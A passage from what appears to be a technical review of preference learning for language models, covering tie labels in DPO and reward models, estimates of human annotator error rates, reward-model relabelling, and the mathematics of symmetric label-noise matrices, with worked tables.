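$$\hat{d} = d + \log\frac{2\nu + (1 + \nu^2)e^{-d}}{1 + \nu^2 + 2\nu e^{-d}}$$

The added term has the opposite sign to $d$, so the learner underestimates every difference, by at most $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$. This limit is 0.22 when $\nu = 2$ and 0.96 when $\nu = 5$. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so the error doesn't affect a system that just picks the highest-scoring answer. It can matter in reinforcement learning, which balances the gain in score against a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

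Liu, Ge and Zhu also proposed a correction for datasets that contain no ties. It calculates the underestimate for a chosen value of $\nu$ and adjusts the margin during training. On a public dataset of conversations with an assistant, a 160-million-parameter model predicted the human choice in 60.4% of test pairs with the correction at $\nu = 5$, against 53.3% without it. A larger model trained with the correction beat ordinary DPO in 56% of comparisons according to one language-model judge and 54% according to another, excluding comparisons the judges called ties.

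To test training with ties, researchers asked two language models whether the answers in each pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 marked 847 as ties and Qwen2 marked 3,553. Both rates are under 3%, far below the 30–44% in the larger Chatbot Arena datasets, although those answers came from other models and people judged them.

Liu, Ge and Zhu found that the Rao–Kupper version of DPO did better against ordinary DPO as the share of tied pairs in training grew, and best when every pair was a tie. The all-ties result can't show that the Rao–Kupper model learned anything from ties, because training only on ties leaves the model unchanged if it starts from the reference model. Ordinary DPO was trained on the same pairs with forced winners, so the result suggests that those forced labels made the model worse than no training at all.

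### Ordinal feedback

An annotator could also say "slightly better". Liu, Pan and colleagues proposed a loss that accepts such grades directly. Each answer becomes a number $z$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is

$$L = -z\log\sigma(d) - (1 - z)\log\sigma(-d)$$

In the training labels, a preference for the first answer (">") is 1, a preference for the second ("<") is 0, and no preference ("=") is 0.5, the half label. "Slightly better" might be 0.75, and Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that it means 75% of people would prefer the first answer.

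The method assumes that the average label equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. If that share is 80%, then with two options, 80% of labels are 1 and 20% are 0. With a '=' option, 60% could be 1 and 40% could be 0.5. Both averages are 0.8, so the expected gradient is the same, but the variance of the labels falls from 0.16 to 0.06. Liu, Pan and colleagues proved that, under their assumption, any such finer scale never raises, and may lower, a standard measure of how easily a model fits random noise.

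They argue against the Rao–Kupper model on practical grounds. A developer has to tune $\nu$, plus more parameters for every extra grade, while a reward model only has to score answers, not predict ties. The papers also disagree about the target: Liu, Pan and colleagues treat the share of people who would choose the first answer, with ties split evenly, as the preference to be learned, while Liu, Ge and Zhu treat it as a distorted measure of an underlying score. Either view works if a developer only needs the order of the answers.

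The researchers used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to produce preference probabilities, then drew labels from these at several levels of detail. They trained two small reward models on the labels and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark outside the training data.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
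| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing '=' accounted for most of the improvement. Accuracy on pairs from the training dataset stayed at 93–94%. The simulation was also designed to satisfy the assumption about averages, but people who avoid the '=' button or favour one side when unsure would violate it.

Another experiment fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no steady trend between 0% and 75% ties. This is still a good result for ties, since only 8,192 pairs had a winner at 75%. At 100% ties, the models' accuracies fell to 44% and 49%. Their loss was 0.693, or $\log 2$, which a model gets by giving every answer the same score.

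### Ties that remove irrelevant preferences

Training on ties can also teach a model what to ignore. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) describes a method that collects pairs of equal value and trains on them with ordinary DPO. The method either picks each pair's winner at random or labels the pair twice, once in each direction. Labeling a pair in both directions gives exactly twice the loss of giving it a single label of one half.

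Suppose a model recommends hotels, and in its training data the better hotel nearly always has the higher street number. The model may learn to favour high street numbers. If two hotels match in price, rating, location and amenities but have different street numbers, any gap between their scores must come from irrelevant details such as the street number. Training on a '=' ("no preference") label for that pair can close the gap only by reducing the weight on those details.

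Thornley and colleagues built such a test for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Hotel quality had a correlation of 0.99 with the irrelevant features during training, and they reversed this correlation for the test. A model trained only on pairs with a winner chose the better hotel 64% of the time. Adding 30% more pairs, all near-ties that differed strongly in irrelevant features, raised accuracy to 87%. Near-ties that differed little in those features raised it to 77%, so the gain didn't come just from having more data. Accuracy under the original correlation stayed at about 92%.

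Chen and colleagues found that tied pairs harmed ordinary DPO, even though the labels on those pairs were also nearly arbitrary. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues measured quality on the task the model had trained for, where limiting how much the model changes can lower performance, while Thornley and colleagues looked for preferences that fail when conditions change. Thornley and colleagues also constructed their near-ties deliberately, and a developer who relies on annotators to find ties would get a less tidy set.

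### When labelers may decline to choose

*When Labelers Stay Silent*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, observes that many pairs in standard benchmarks differ by less than a labeler can detect. Its method lets labelers declare a tie, sorts the ties into "both good" and "both bad", and uses training objectives designed for them. According to its abstract, training on labels from small models that can declare ties produces better-aligned systems than training on labels from large language models or human experts who must choose. The abstract concludes that allowing for the differences a labeler can't detect matters more than making the labeler more capable.

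Suppose a large model can judge 800 of 1,000 pairs and guesses on the other 200. About 100 of its labels will be wrong. A small model that can judge only 600 pairs and answers "=" on the other 400 will give fewer directional labels, but all of them will be right if it correctly identifies the pairs it can't judge.

But the comparison in the abstract doesn't isolate the effect of allowing ties, because the labeler, the permitted answers, and the way training uses the labels all change at once. "Both good" and "both bad" also carry information about absolute quality, which a forced choice or a plain "=" doesn't.

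It is therefore unclear how much the tie option itself contributes. If the large model's guesses split evenly, forced choice moves the scores in the same direction, on average, as half labels do. An advantage over forced choice would have to come from less random labels, from avoiding bias in the guesses, or from the sorting and the new objectives. A cleaner experiment would have each labeler judge the same pairs with and without the tie option, then train on both sets of labels with the same loss. It would also show whether a large model that is allowed to answer "tie" does even better, which the abstract leaves open.

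It also matters whether the small model's "no preference" answers match real ties. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of language models as judges, counts a tie as "resolution loss" when people agree that one answer is better. In one set of 100 question-answering pairs, both human annotators preferred the same side in 91, so a judge that answered '=' on one of these pairs would usually have missed a real difference. If training uses half labels or a tie model, such a mistake pushes the two answers' scores closer together when they should be apart.

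There is some evidence that people can sort ties by quality. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators judged 100 pairs of reasoning paths as better, worse, equally good or equally bad. All three gave the same label to 70 pairs, and chance-corrected agreement between any two annotators was between 0.67 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect. They still differed on what counts as bad: two annotators each labeled 30 pairs "equally bad", while the third labeled 18. Reasoning often contains errors that a reader can point to, but to sort ties between two pieces of advice about sleep, annotators would first have to agree on how good an answer must be to count as good.

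## Annotator errors: definition, frequency and where they fall

An annotator makes an error when the label they record differs from the one they would give on careful reflection. For example, they might click the wrong answer by accident. Or they might pick the plan about sleep after skimming it, when they would change their mind if they noticed that it recommends an evening nap.

### Errors and disagreements

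The definition compares each annotator only with themselves, so two annotators can give opposite labels and both be right. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly treats disagreement as noise when it comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and as signal when annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

In real labels, errors are hard to separate from differences in preference. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets, starting from 100 examples of each. Annotators wanted different lengths and formats, and they differed over when a model should refuse a request and which of two refusals was better. Those disagreements aren't errors, but annotators also disagreed about answers containing mistakes that were hard to detect. Suppose one annotator notices a wrong date and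 rejects the answer, while another misses it and chooses the answer. The second annotator has made an error if noticing the date would have changed their choice, but the same label would be correct if they had seen the date and thought it trivial.

A researcher also cannot find the errors by looking for randomness, because some errors are systematic. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic from random variation because a model can learn only the systematic part, but that part can include errors. For example, an annotator who always clicks on the left-hand answer when tired produces a pattern that a model could learn, even though the annotator would disown every label it affected.

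When two options are nearly tied, an annotator may choose one at random. That choice is an error if the interface offers a "no preference" answer and the annotator would give that answer after careful thought. If the interface forces a choice, the same guess isn't an error. An annotator with a slight preference may also choose differently when shown the same pair again. The less frequent choice is an error only if they would take it back after thinking longer.

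### Preferences made up on the spot

Some annotators have no stable answer to give. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in the kind of data developers use for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One of their sources was PRISM, a dataset in which people score language-model replies on a 100-point scale. One annotator saw the same exchange three times, in which the user writes "Hello" and the model returns the greeting and offers help, and scored the reply 10, then 50, then 100.

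Survey researchers call such a response a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers at other times. The definition of an error works fairly well for the greeting. On reflection the annotator would probably say that the reply is fine and that there is little to judge. If the annotator were comparing two such greetings, the considered label would be '=', and a label preferring either one would be an error.

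In a harder case from PRISM, an annotator scored a neutral reply to the question of whether Kanye West is a good role model once at 87 and once at 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the score probably depended on which of these occurred to the annotator that day. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, one that a person assembles while answering. There is no basis for calling either score the error, because careful reflection doesn't settle the answer. Thinking longer may bring up another consideration and change the answer again, and it may itself create the preference it was meant to uncover.

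The definition therefore works only for pairs on which a person's considered answers become consistent. A researcher would have to ask several times, varying the order and wording, to find out whether they do. Where they don't, the best available record is how often the person gives each answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on these frequencies can be reasonable, because someone who chooses one answer over another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it. But they object to treating all variation this way, because some of it depends on the order of presentation or the surface wording, and a model shouldn't learn those effects.

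Asking annotators to confirm their labels may not help much. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested people for choice blindness, which is failing to notice that an experimenter has secretly swapped the option they chose for the one they rejected. Participants compared unfamiliar texts and missed 91% of the swaps. An annotator asked to confirm a label that was recorded backwards might well approve it. It is safer to have the annotator compare the outputs again without seeing the old label. The result is weaker evidence that the participants never had a preference, since people can forget a real one.

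### Inferring an error rate from agreement

In most preference datasets, no annotator judges the same output twice. Many do have labels from two annotators on at least some pairs, and the annotators' rate of agreement gives an estimate of how often they err.

Suppose that both annotators would give the same label on reflection, and that each independently records a wrong label with probability $\varepsilon$. Under forced choice they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

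$$A = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

With '=' as a third label, two annotators who are both wrong may still disagree. If either wrong label is equally likely, they match half the time. Writing $\eta$ for the noise rate,

$$A = (1-\eta)^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}$$

Solving for the error rates gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}, \qquad \eta = \frac{2-\sqrt{6A-2}}{3}$$

| Agreement between two annotators | Implied error rate, two labels | Implied error rate, three labels |
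|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 10.9% |
| 73% | 16.1% | 15.2% |
| 65% | 22.6% | 20.7% |

The error rate is well below the disagreement rate because a mistake by either annotator is enough to make them disagree. Two annotators who agree on 73% of pairs disagree on 27%, but each is wrong on only about 16%.

These estimates are too high when people want different things. If 84% of readers always prefer the short answer about sleep, 16% always prefer the plan, and nobody makes a mistake, two readers drawn at random agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%. The formula for two labels would then give an error rate of 16%, which is the size of the minority.

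When errors and disagreement both occur, let $T$ be the share of pairs on which two annotators' considered preferences match. An error by exactly one of them turns agreement into disagreement, or the reverse, so under forced choice

$$A = T - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(2T-1)$$

If $T$ is 85%, an error rate of about 9.5% is enough to produce 73% agreement. Ordinary labels aren't enough to estimate $T$. That requires asking the same people repeated questions, as in Saravanan and colleagues' method.

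Two other departures from the assumptions push the estimate down. If both annotators pick the longer answer when they are in a hurry, they make the same errors, which count as agreement. Errors may also cluster on certain pairs. Suppose annotators never err on half the pairs and err 40% of the time on the rest. Their average error rate is 20%, but they agree on 76% of pairs, which the formula converts to an error rate of 14%. An agreement rate alone therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the error rate.

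### Where "20–40%" comes from

Papers on robust training often give a range for how much preference data is wrong. *PORT* (2026), which proposes a method for training on noisy preferences, gives 20–40% of the annotations in commonly used datasets. It cites another paper on a robust training method for this range, which originally comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024).

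Gao and colleagues compiled noise rates from earlier papers rather than measuring them. Only one of the ten rows in their table is for human labels. It lists 19–37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models, a figure they attribute to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. The other nine rows are for reward models and for language models that label data according to written principles, with rates from 15% to a little over 41%. Those nine rates measure how often a model's choice differed from a reference label, so they are a poor guide to how often people misreport their own preferences.

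The human figure also needs care, because Gao and colleagues count a preference as noisy when it disagrees with a ground truth such as an expert's preference. By this standard, a crowd worker's label can be noisy even if the worker sincerely wants a shorter answer than the expert does. The expert may also be wrong. If experts and crowd workers erred equally often, and errors were the only reason they disagreed, a disagreement rate of 19% would correspond to an error rate of about 11%, and 37% to about 25%. *PORT*'s term "labeling errors" is therefore stronger than the compiled numbers support.

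### Relabelling by a reward model

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gives newer figures for two widely used datasets. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training comparisons of replies in conversations with an assistant, and TL;DR has 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed each label where the model scored the rejected answer higher. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF (roughly 40,000) and 20% in TL;DR (roughly 19,000). The paper does not report that people rechecked the reversed pairs.

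A reward model can disagree with a label even when the annotator made no mistake. In the Bradley–Terry example, 27 people in 100 chose the lower-scoring answer about sleep. A reward model that had learned both scores perfectly would reverse all 27 labels, even if every voter had meant their choice. It would also reverse labels that reflect a minority taste for brevity or plain formatting. Xu and colleagues give two reasons why a reward model may disagree with the labels it was trained on, and neither implies that the annotator made an error. The pair may lack any strong feature for the model to use, or its features may conflict with stronger ones elsewhere in the data.

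They tested the new labels by training a 3-billion-parameter language model with DPO on each version of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model with the model before DPO.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Labels after reversal | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so chance could explain the gain on TL;DR but not the larger gain on HH-RLHF. Even the larger gain may not come from correcting errors, because removing minority tastes makes the labels more uniform, and a judge model whose preferences match the majority's would score the result higher whether or not the removed labels were errors. The 25% is best read as the share of labels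 that were inconsistent with the others according to a particular reward model.

### People compared with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues came closer to measuring errors as defined here, because they looked for annotators who contradicted themselves. In PRISM they found 683 cases where one person scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of these the scores were at least 15 points apart. The rate for the median annotator was 56%. The overall rate is much lower, so annotators with many such cases must have been more consistent than those with few.

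Their other dataset was PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Here 100 annotators had rated seven pairs of similar prompts, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases. That figure includes too much, since in four of the seven pairs one prompt really was more harmful and deserved a higher rating. The researchers' separate results for the two groups are more useful:

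- On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points, and another 12.5% by 16 to 30 points. One annotator rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version of it at 0.
- On the four unequal pairs, annotators rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases.

The 7.9% is the paper's closest figure to a reversal rate, since someone with those ratings would presumably name the wrong prompt if asked which was worse. It still depends on the researchers' view of which prompt was worse. None of the figures converts directly into a noise rate for comparisons, because a person who scores generously on Monday and harshly on Friday may give the same reply 80 and then 50, yet prefer it to the same alternative on both days.

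Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistent annotators can change a group's verdict. When the researchers filtered out the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the others did. They argue that inconsistency doesn't average out like symmetric noise, because inconsistent annotators tend to judge more leniently.

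The scale could partly explain the link. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict annotators would look reliable even if they paid no more attention than anyone else. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes. The 18.6% shows that a panel's verdict can depend heavily on who is on it, but not that the filtered verdicts were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

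The inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, and demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation. Both findings are evidence against the simplest explanation, that a few careless people cause the inconsistencies. The second also means that a developer couldn't use those traits to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

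### Close calls and easy pairs

Annotators make more errors on some questions than on others. The clearest measurement comes from a survey about advertising auctions that Peri, Curry and colleagues (2021) ran for *PreferenceNet* to see how noisy human judgments are. They told 140 people that an auction is fair if it shows each advertisement to two demographic groups at equal rates, and asked each person to judge 30 scenarios as fair or unfair. Each scenario had a numerical fairness score, and participants' answers switched between "fair" and "unfair" at a score of about 0.7. Their answers were noisiest near that score.

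Peri and colleagues expected the noise to fade to zero for scenarios far from the boundary, as a standard probit curve predicts. Instead it levelled off. Their fitted model, with $x$ as the scenario's score, $\mu$ as the boundary and $\sigma$ as the standard deviation, amounts to

$$P(\text{flip}) = \max\left(1 - 1.05\,\Phi\left(\frac{|x-\mu|}{\sigma}\right),\ 0.15\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The published formula has a minimum, which would make 15% a ceiling, but the paper's text describes a floor.) The chance of a flipped judgment is 47.5% at the boundary, about 27% half a standard deviation away, and 15% from about 0.9 standard deviations onwards.

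The peak and the floor probably have different causes. People may draw the line between fair and unfair in different places. Someone whose own boundary is 0.6 will always contradict the majority on a scenario scored 0.65, even on reflection, so many of the flips near the boundary could be disagreement. Small differences in boundaries can't explain flips far from the line, so the floor is better evidence of error, from either inattention or misunderstanding the instructions. The survey paid a fixed sum per completion, and the median participant finished in six minutes, or about 12 seconds per scenario.

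The participants judged one scenario at a time, so the 15% may not carry over to comparisons. A second survey asked 345 people to compare pairs, but it gave them no definition of fairness, so there were no correct answers to measure errors against. If comparisons had the same minimum error rate, the better output could never win more than 85% of the votes, and a Bradley–Terry learner would never infer a score difference above 1.73, however large the true difference. With the 5% error rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the limit would be 2.94.

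Language models used as labellers also do worst on close pairs. Xu and colleagues ranked GPT-4o's labels by the margin a reward model gave them. Labels with large positive margins mostly matched the human reference, and agreement fell as the margin shrank. They estimated an accuracy just above 50% for the middle of the ranking. The reference was the set of human labels after a reward model had reversed some of them, so the result partly reflects that model.

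Annotators make more errors on close calls, so some experiments inject errors mainly into near-tie pairs, and some training losses let the error rate vary by pair. Errors on easy pairs are rarer but can do more harm, because each one favours a clearly worse output.

### When the reference is wrong

To count errors at scale, researchers often judge labels against a formula instead of the annotator's considered answer. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared labels from people with labels from such a formula on simulated robot tasks. The formula labeled whichever three-second clip earned more of the task's built-in reward as the better one. The human annotators were the researchers themselves, who watched the clips and could choose a neutral option. The human labels often differed from the formula's on every task.

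In one example, an ant-like robot has to reach a goal. The script prefers the clip in which the robot is nearer the goal, even though it has flipped onto its back. The human prefers the other clip. The human labellers had written instructions to mark down a fallen robot even if it was closer, so they and the script were applying different standards. A study that scored the humans against the script would have counted answers that followed the instructions as errors.

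Training results support the same conclusion. On the walking and hopping tasks, a standard reward model that scores each moment separately led to an average performance of 79.6 with scripted labels and 62.4 with human ones. Kim and colleagues' model, which takes into account what the robot did earlier in the clip, reached 80.1 with scripted labels and 83.7 with human ones. Results varied widely between runs on some tasks, but if the human labels had simply contained more random mistakes, both models should have done worse with them.

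## The symmetric corruption model for three answers

Real annotators' errors are hard to count, so researchers often study the harm errors do by adding them on purpose. They start from labels they treat as correct, replace some at random, and measure how much worse a model trained on the result performs. Symmetric corruption is the simplest replacement rule for three answers because its only setting is the noise rate η.

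### The transition matrix

For each label, the simulation decides with probability η to replace it. If it does, it tosses a fair coin to choose between the other two labels. A '>' therefore stays '>' with probability 1 − η, and becomes '=' or '<' with probability η/2 each. The same rule for all three labels gives this transition matrix:

| True label | Chance of recording '>' | Chance of recording '=' | Chance of recording '<' |
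|---|---|---|---|
| '>' | 1 − η | η/2 | η/2 |
| '=' | η/2 | 1 − η | η/2 |
| '<' | η/2 | η/2 | 1 − η |

Ye and colleagues used this matrix in their study of question-answering models. In their example, '>' turns into '=' with probability 0.5, but that probability applies only to labels already selected for replacement. So at a noise rate of 0.3, 15% of all '>' labels turn into '='.

The matrix produces three kinds of error. A reversal swaps '>' and '<', which pushes the scores the wrong way. An erasure turns '>' or '<' into '=', which removes a correct push. A false preference turns '=' into '>' or '<', which adds a push where there should be none.

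Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, describe the same kind of noise differently. With probability $p$, the simulation discards the label and draws a new one at random from all the possible labels, including the original. With three labels, a third of these draws return the original, so η = 2p/3. An annotator who clicked one of three buttons at random, without reading, on a share $p$ of the pairs would produce this noise. At a noise rate of 0.3, the annotator does this on 45% of pairs.

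### How the directional signal shrinks

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the true shares of '>', '<' and '='. The expected shares after corruption are

$$P'(>) = (1-\eta)\,a + \tfrac{\eta}{2}(b + c), \qquad P'(<) = (1-\eta)\,b + \tfrac{\eta}{2}(a + c)$$

The ties add the same amount to both, so they cancel when we subtract:

$$P'(>) - P'(<) = \left(1 - \tfrac{3\eta}{2}\right)(a - b)$$

The factor is easy to check by scoring '>' as +1, '=' as 0 and '<' as −1. An erasure changes a directional label's score by one point, and a reversal changes it by two. The two errors are equally common, so the average change per error is 1.5 points.

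At η = 2/3 the factor is zero. Every true label is then equally likely to become '>', '=' or '<', so collecting more labels can't help. Above 2/3 the factor is negative, so the less popular output gets more votes.

Under forced choice, the usual model flips each label with probability ε. Every error reverses a preference, so the average signal is multiplied by 1 − 2ε and vanishes at ε = 1/2. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives the same shrinkage for DPO. If people prefer the first answer 60% of the time and 30% of labels flip, the best-fitting model learns a preference of 54%, which is 4 points from an even split instead of 10.

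| Noise rate | Signal left, three labels | Signal left, two labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0% |

A study that reports 30% noise with three labels has thus tested milder noise than one that flips 30% of forced choices. If the learner discards every '=', it loses 15% of the labels that began as directional, and 0.15/0.85, or about 18%, of those that remain are reversed. For a noise rate η, the reversed share is η/(2 − η).

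Suppose 1,000 pairs have 500 '>' labels, 300 '<' labels and 200 '=' labels, and η is 0.3. The expected counts are:

| True label | Pairs | Recorded '>' | Recorded '=' | Recorded '<' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| '>' | 500 | 350 | 75 | 75 |
| '=' | 200 | 30 | 140 | 30 |
| '<' | 300 | 45 | 45 | 210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 425 | 260 | 315 |

The lead of '>' over '<' falls from 200 labels to 110, or 55% of the original. Ties rise from 200 to 260 because this kind of noise moves every label's share towards one third. If ties had made up more than a third of the true labels, their number would have fallen. Of the 740 directional labels, 560 are right, 120 are reversals and 60 are false preferences.

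### Why the tie share matters

In this example, 76% of the directional labels are right. For any noise rate and tie share $c$, the share is

$$\frac{(1-\eta)(1-c)}{(1-\eta/2)(1-c) + \eta c}$$

The numerator counts directional labels that survive unchanged. The denominator adds the reversals and the false preferences. With more ties there are fewer true preferences to preserve and more chances to invent one:

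| Tie share | Right, η = 0.1 | Right, η = 0.3 | Reversals, η = 0.3 | False preferences, η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| 20% | 92% | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| 40% | 89% | 67% | 14% | 19% |
| 60% | 82% | 54% | 12% | 35% |
| 80% | 67% | 34% | 7% | 59% |

At η = 0.3, most directional labels in a dataset with 80% ties are wrong, although the noise rate is less than half of the 2/3 limit. Right labels still outnumber reversals by 14 to 3 in every row. The decline comes entirely from false preferences, so its effect depends on how the learner uses them. If both outputs are good, favouring one may do little harm. But in Ye and colleagues' setup, a tie can also mean both answers are wrong, and a false preference then trains both models on a wrong answer.

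### Swapping the outputs when there are two labels

An annotator may make more errors in one direction than the other, for example by favouring the output on the left. Liang and colleagues argue briefly that, with two labels, this does not affect preference learning, because swapping the two outputs also swaps the correct label. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the full argument.

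In their example, 80% of the true labels are '>'. The annotator never gets these wrong but reverses half of the '<' labels. Now toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the outputs and turn the label around. A true '>' in the shuffled data has an 80% chance of being an original '>', with no errors, and a 20% chance of being a turned '<', with 50% errors. The error rate is therefore 10%, and the same calculation gives 10% for '<'. If π is the original share of '>' and the two error rates are $\varepsilon_>$ and $\varepsilon_<$, the common rate is

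$$\varepsilon = \pi\,\varepsilon_> + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon_<$$

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the chosen output's score minus the rejected output's, which is the same wherever the outputs appear on the screen, so the learner doesn't have to shuffle them.

But the common rate is an average over all pairs, and it describes each pair only if an output's position is unrelated to its content. Nishimori and colleagues mention annotators who favour GPT-4's answers over an older model's regardless of quality. Suppose a dataset always puts GPT-4's answer first, and GPT-4's answer is better in 400 pairs and worse in 600. The annotator never errs when GPT-4's answer is better and errs 40% of the time when it is worse, so the average error rate is 24%. Symmetric noise at that rate would leave 552 of the 1,000 labels in favour of the older model. This annotator's labels instead favour GPT-4 in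 640 pairs, and a reward model that can distinguish the two styles will learn to favour GPT-4's, even though its answers are worse in most pairs.

Showing the outputs in random order doesn't remove a bias towards GPT-4's style, because the bias applies whichever side the answer appears on.

### Swapping the outputs when there are three labels

A transition matrix for three labels can have six different error rates. Swapping the outputs exchanges '>' and '<' but leaves '=' as it is, so it can only average the rates in pairs: '>' to '<' with '<' to '>', '>' to '=' with '<' to '=', and '=' to '>' with '=' to '<'. A reversal never becomes an erasure. Three free rates remain:

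| True label | Chance of recording '>' | Chance of recording '=' | Chance of recording '<' |
|---|---|---|---|
| '>' | 1 − r − e | e | r |
| '=' | v | 1 − 2v | v |
| '<' | r | e | 1 − r − e |

Here $r$ is the reversal rate, $e$ is the erasure rate and $v$ is the rate of false preferences in each direction, so a true tie becomes a false preference with probability $2v$. Symmetric corruption is the special case $r = e = v = \eta/2$.

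Shuffling makes '>' and '<' equally common over the whole dataset, so the directional signal now has to refer to a fixed comparison, such as votes for model A against votes for model B. With $a$ and $b$ as those two shares,

$$P'(A) - P'(B) = (1-r-e)(a-b) - r(a-b) + v(c-c) = (1 - e - 2r)(a-b)$$

The factor does not contain $v$. How much of the signal survives therefore depends on what kind of errors annotators make, as the earlier 1,000 pairs show when '>' is a vote for A and '<' a vote for B:

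| Errors | Votes for A / tie / votes for B | Lead of A | Directional labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 / 200 / 300 | 200 | 800 of 800 |
| Symmetric, η = 0.3 | 425 / 260 / 315 | 110 | 560 of 740 |
| Only erasures, e = 0.3 | 350 / 440 / 210 | 140 | 560 of 560 |
| Only reversals, r = 0.3 | 440 / 200 / 360 | 80 | 560 of 800 |
| Only false preferences, v = 0.5 | 600 / 0 / 400 | 200 | 800 of 1,000 |

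In the last row nobody uses the '=' button, a fifth of the labels are wrong, and A's lead is still 200.

False preferences do add randomness. If 1,000 pairs have 125 votes for A, 75 for B and 800 ties, corrupting them with all three rates at 0.15 reduces A's expected lead from 50 votes to 27.5, with a standard deviation of about 19. Without the false preferences, the expected lead would be the same but the standard deviation would be about 10, making the true winner much easier to identify.

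They also make preferences look weaker to a learner that drops ties and fits the Bradley–Terry model. In this example, if all the votes are on one pair of outputs, the true score difference is 0.51. Reversals and erasures alone reduce the fitted difference to 0.33, and adding false preferences reduces it to 0.13. The sign stays the same because false preferences are split equally between the two outputs.

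In *RoLNiP*, Maheshwara and Manwani (2023) study labels that say whether two items belong to the same class. Swapping the items doesn't change the answer, so the error rates for "same" and "different" can differ. If the rates are equal and below one half, the method works without their values. If they differ, both must be known or estimated, and their sum must be below 1.

### When the assumptions fail

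The matrix starts from a true label, but the previous section described people who have no settled answer to some comparisons. The matrix still applies if a person's considered answers vary with stable frequencies. If they are '>' 70% of the time, '=' 20% and '<' 10%, the matrix converts those frequencies to 53.5%, 26% and 20.5% at η = 0.3. But if the frequencies keep changing as the person thinks longer, there is no fixed distribution to apply the matrix to.

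Simulations avoid this difficulty by calculating the true label. Ye and colleagues score both answers in a pair by F1, which measures overlap with a reference answer, and assign '=' only when the two scores are equal. Every other pair gets a directional label, which has the same chance of being reversed whether the scores differ by 0.01 or 0.9.

Real annotators err more often when the two options are nearly equal. Symmetric corruption reverses too many answers on pairs with an obvious winner, so it may exaggerate the harm from wrong answers.

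An average noise rate below 2/3 can also hide harm, because the rate on some pairs may still be above 2/3. Suppose a fifth of the pairs contain a well-hidden mistake, and η is 0.9 on those and 0.15 on the rest, for an average of 0.3. The labels keep 78% of the signal on the easier pairs, but on the others the signal is multiplied by −0.35, so the worse output tends to get more votes than the better one, and collecting more votes doesn't correct this.

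The assumption that both wrong labels are equally likely fits someone who clicks at random better than it fits a hasty reader. Haste turns a clear '>' into '<' only if it distorts the perceived difference enough to pass through the range where the reader would answer '='. If haste adds the kind of variation in the Rao–Kupper model, with a score difference of 2 and ν = 2, the reader answers '=' 15% of the time and '<' only 6%, so erasures are more than twice as common as reversals. By contrast, the tasters who stated preferences between identical samples tended to avoid '=', which produces many false preferences.

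Simulated errors are also independent of one another, so they average out. In the example with 740 directional labels, A's lead is 110 votes with a standard deviation of 22. Suppose instead that one annotator labels the whole dataset, with a 45% chance of clicking at random throughout and a 55% chance of reading everything. The expected lead is still 110, but the actual lead will be about 200 if the annotator was careful and roughly zero otherwise. Asking the careless annotator to label every pair again would only add more random labels.

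### The limit for any number of labels

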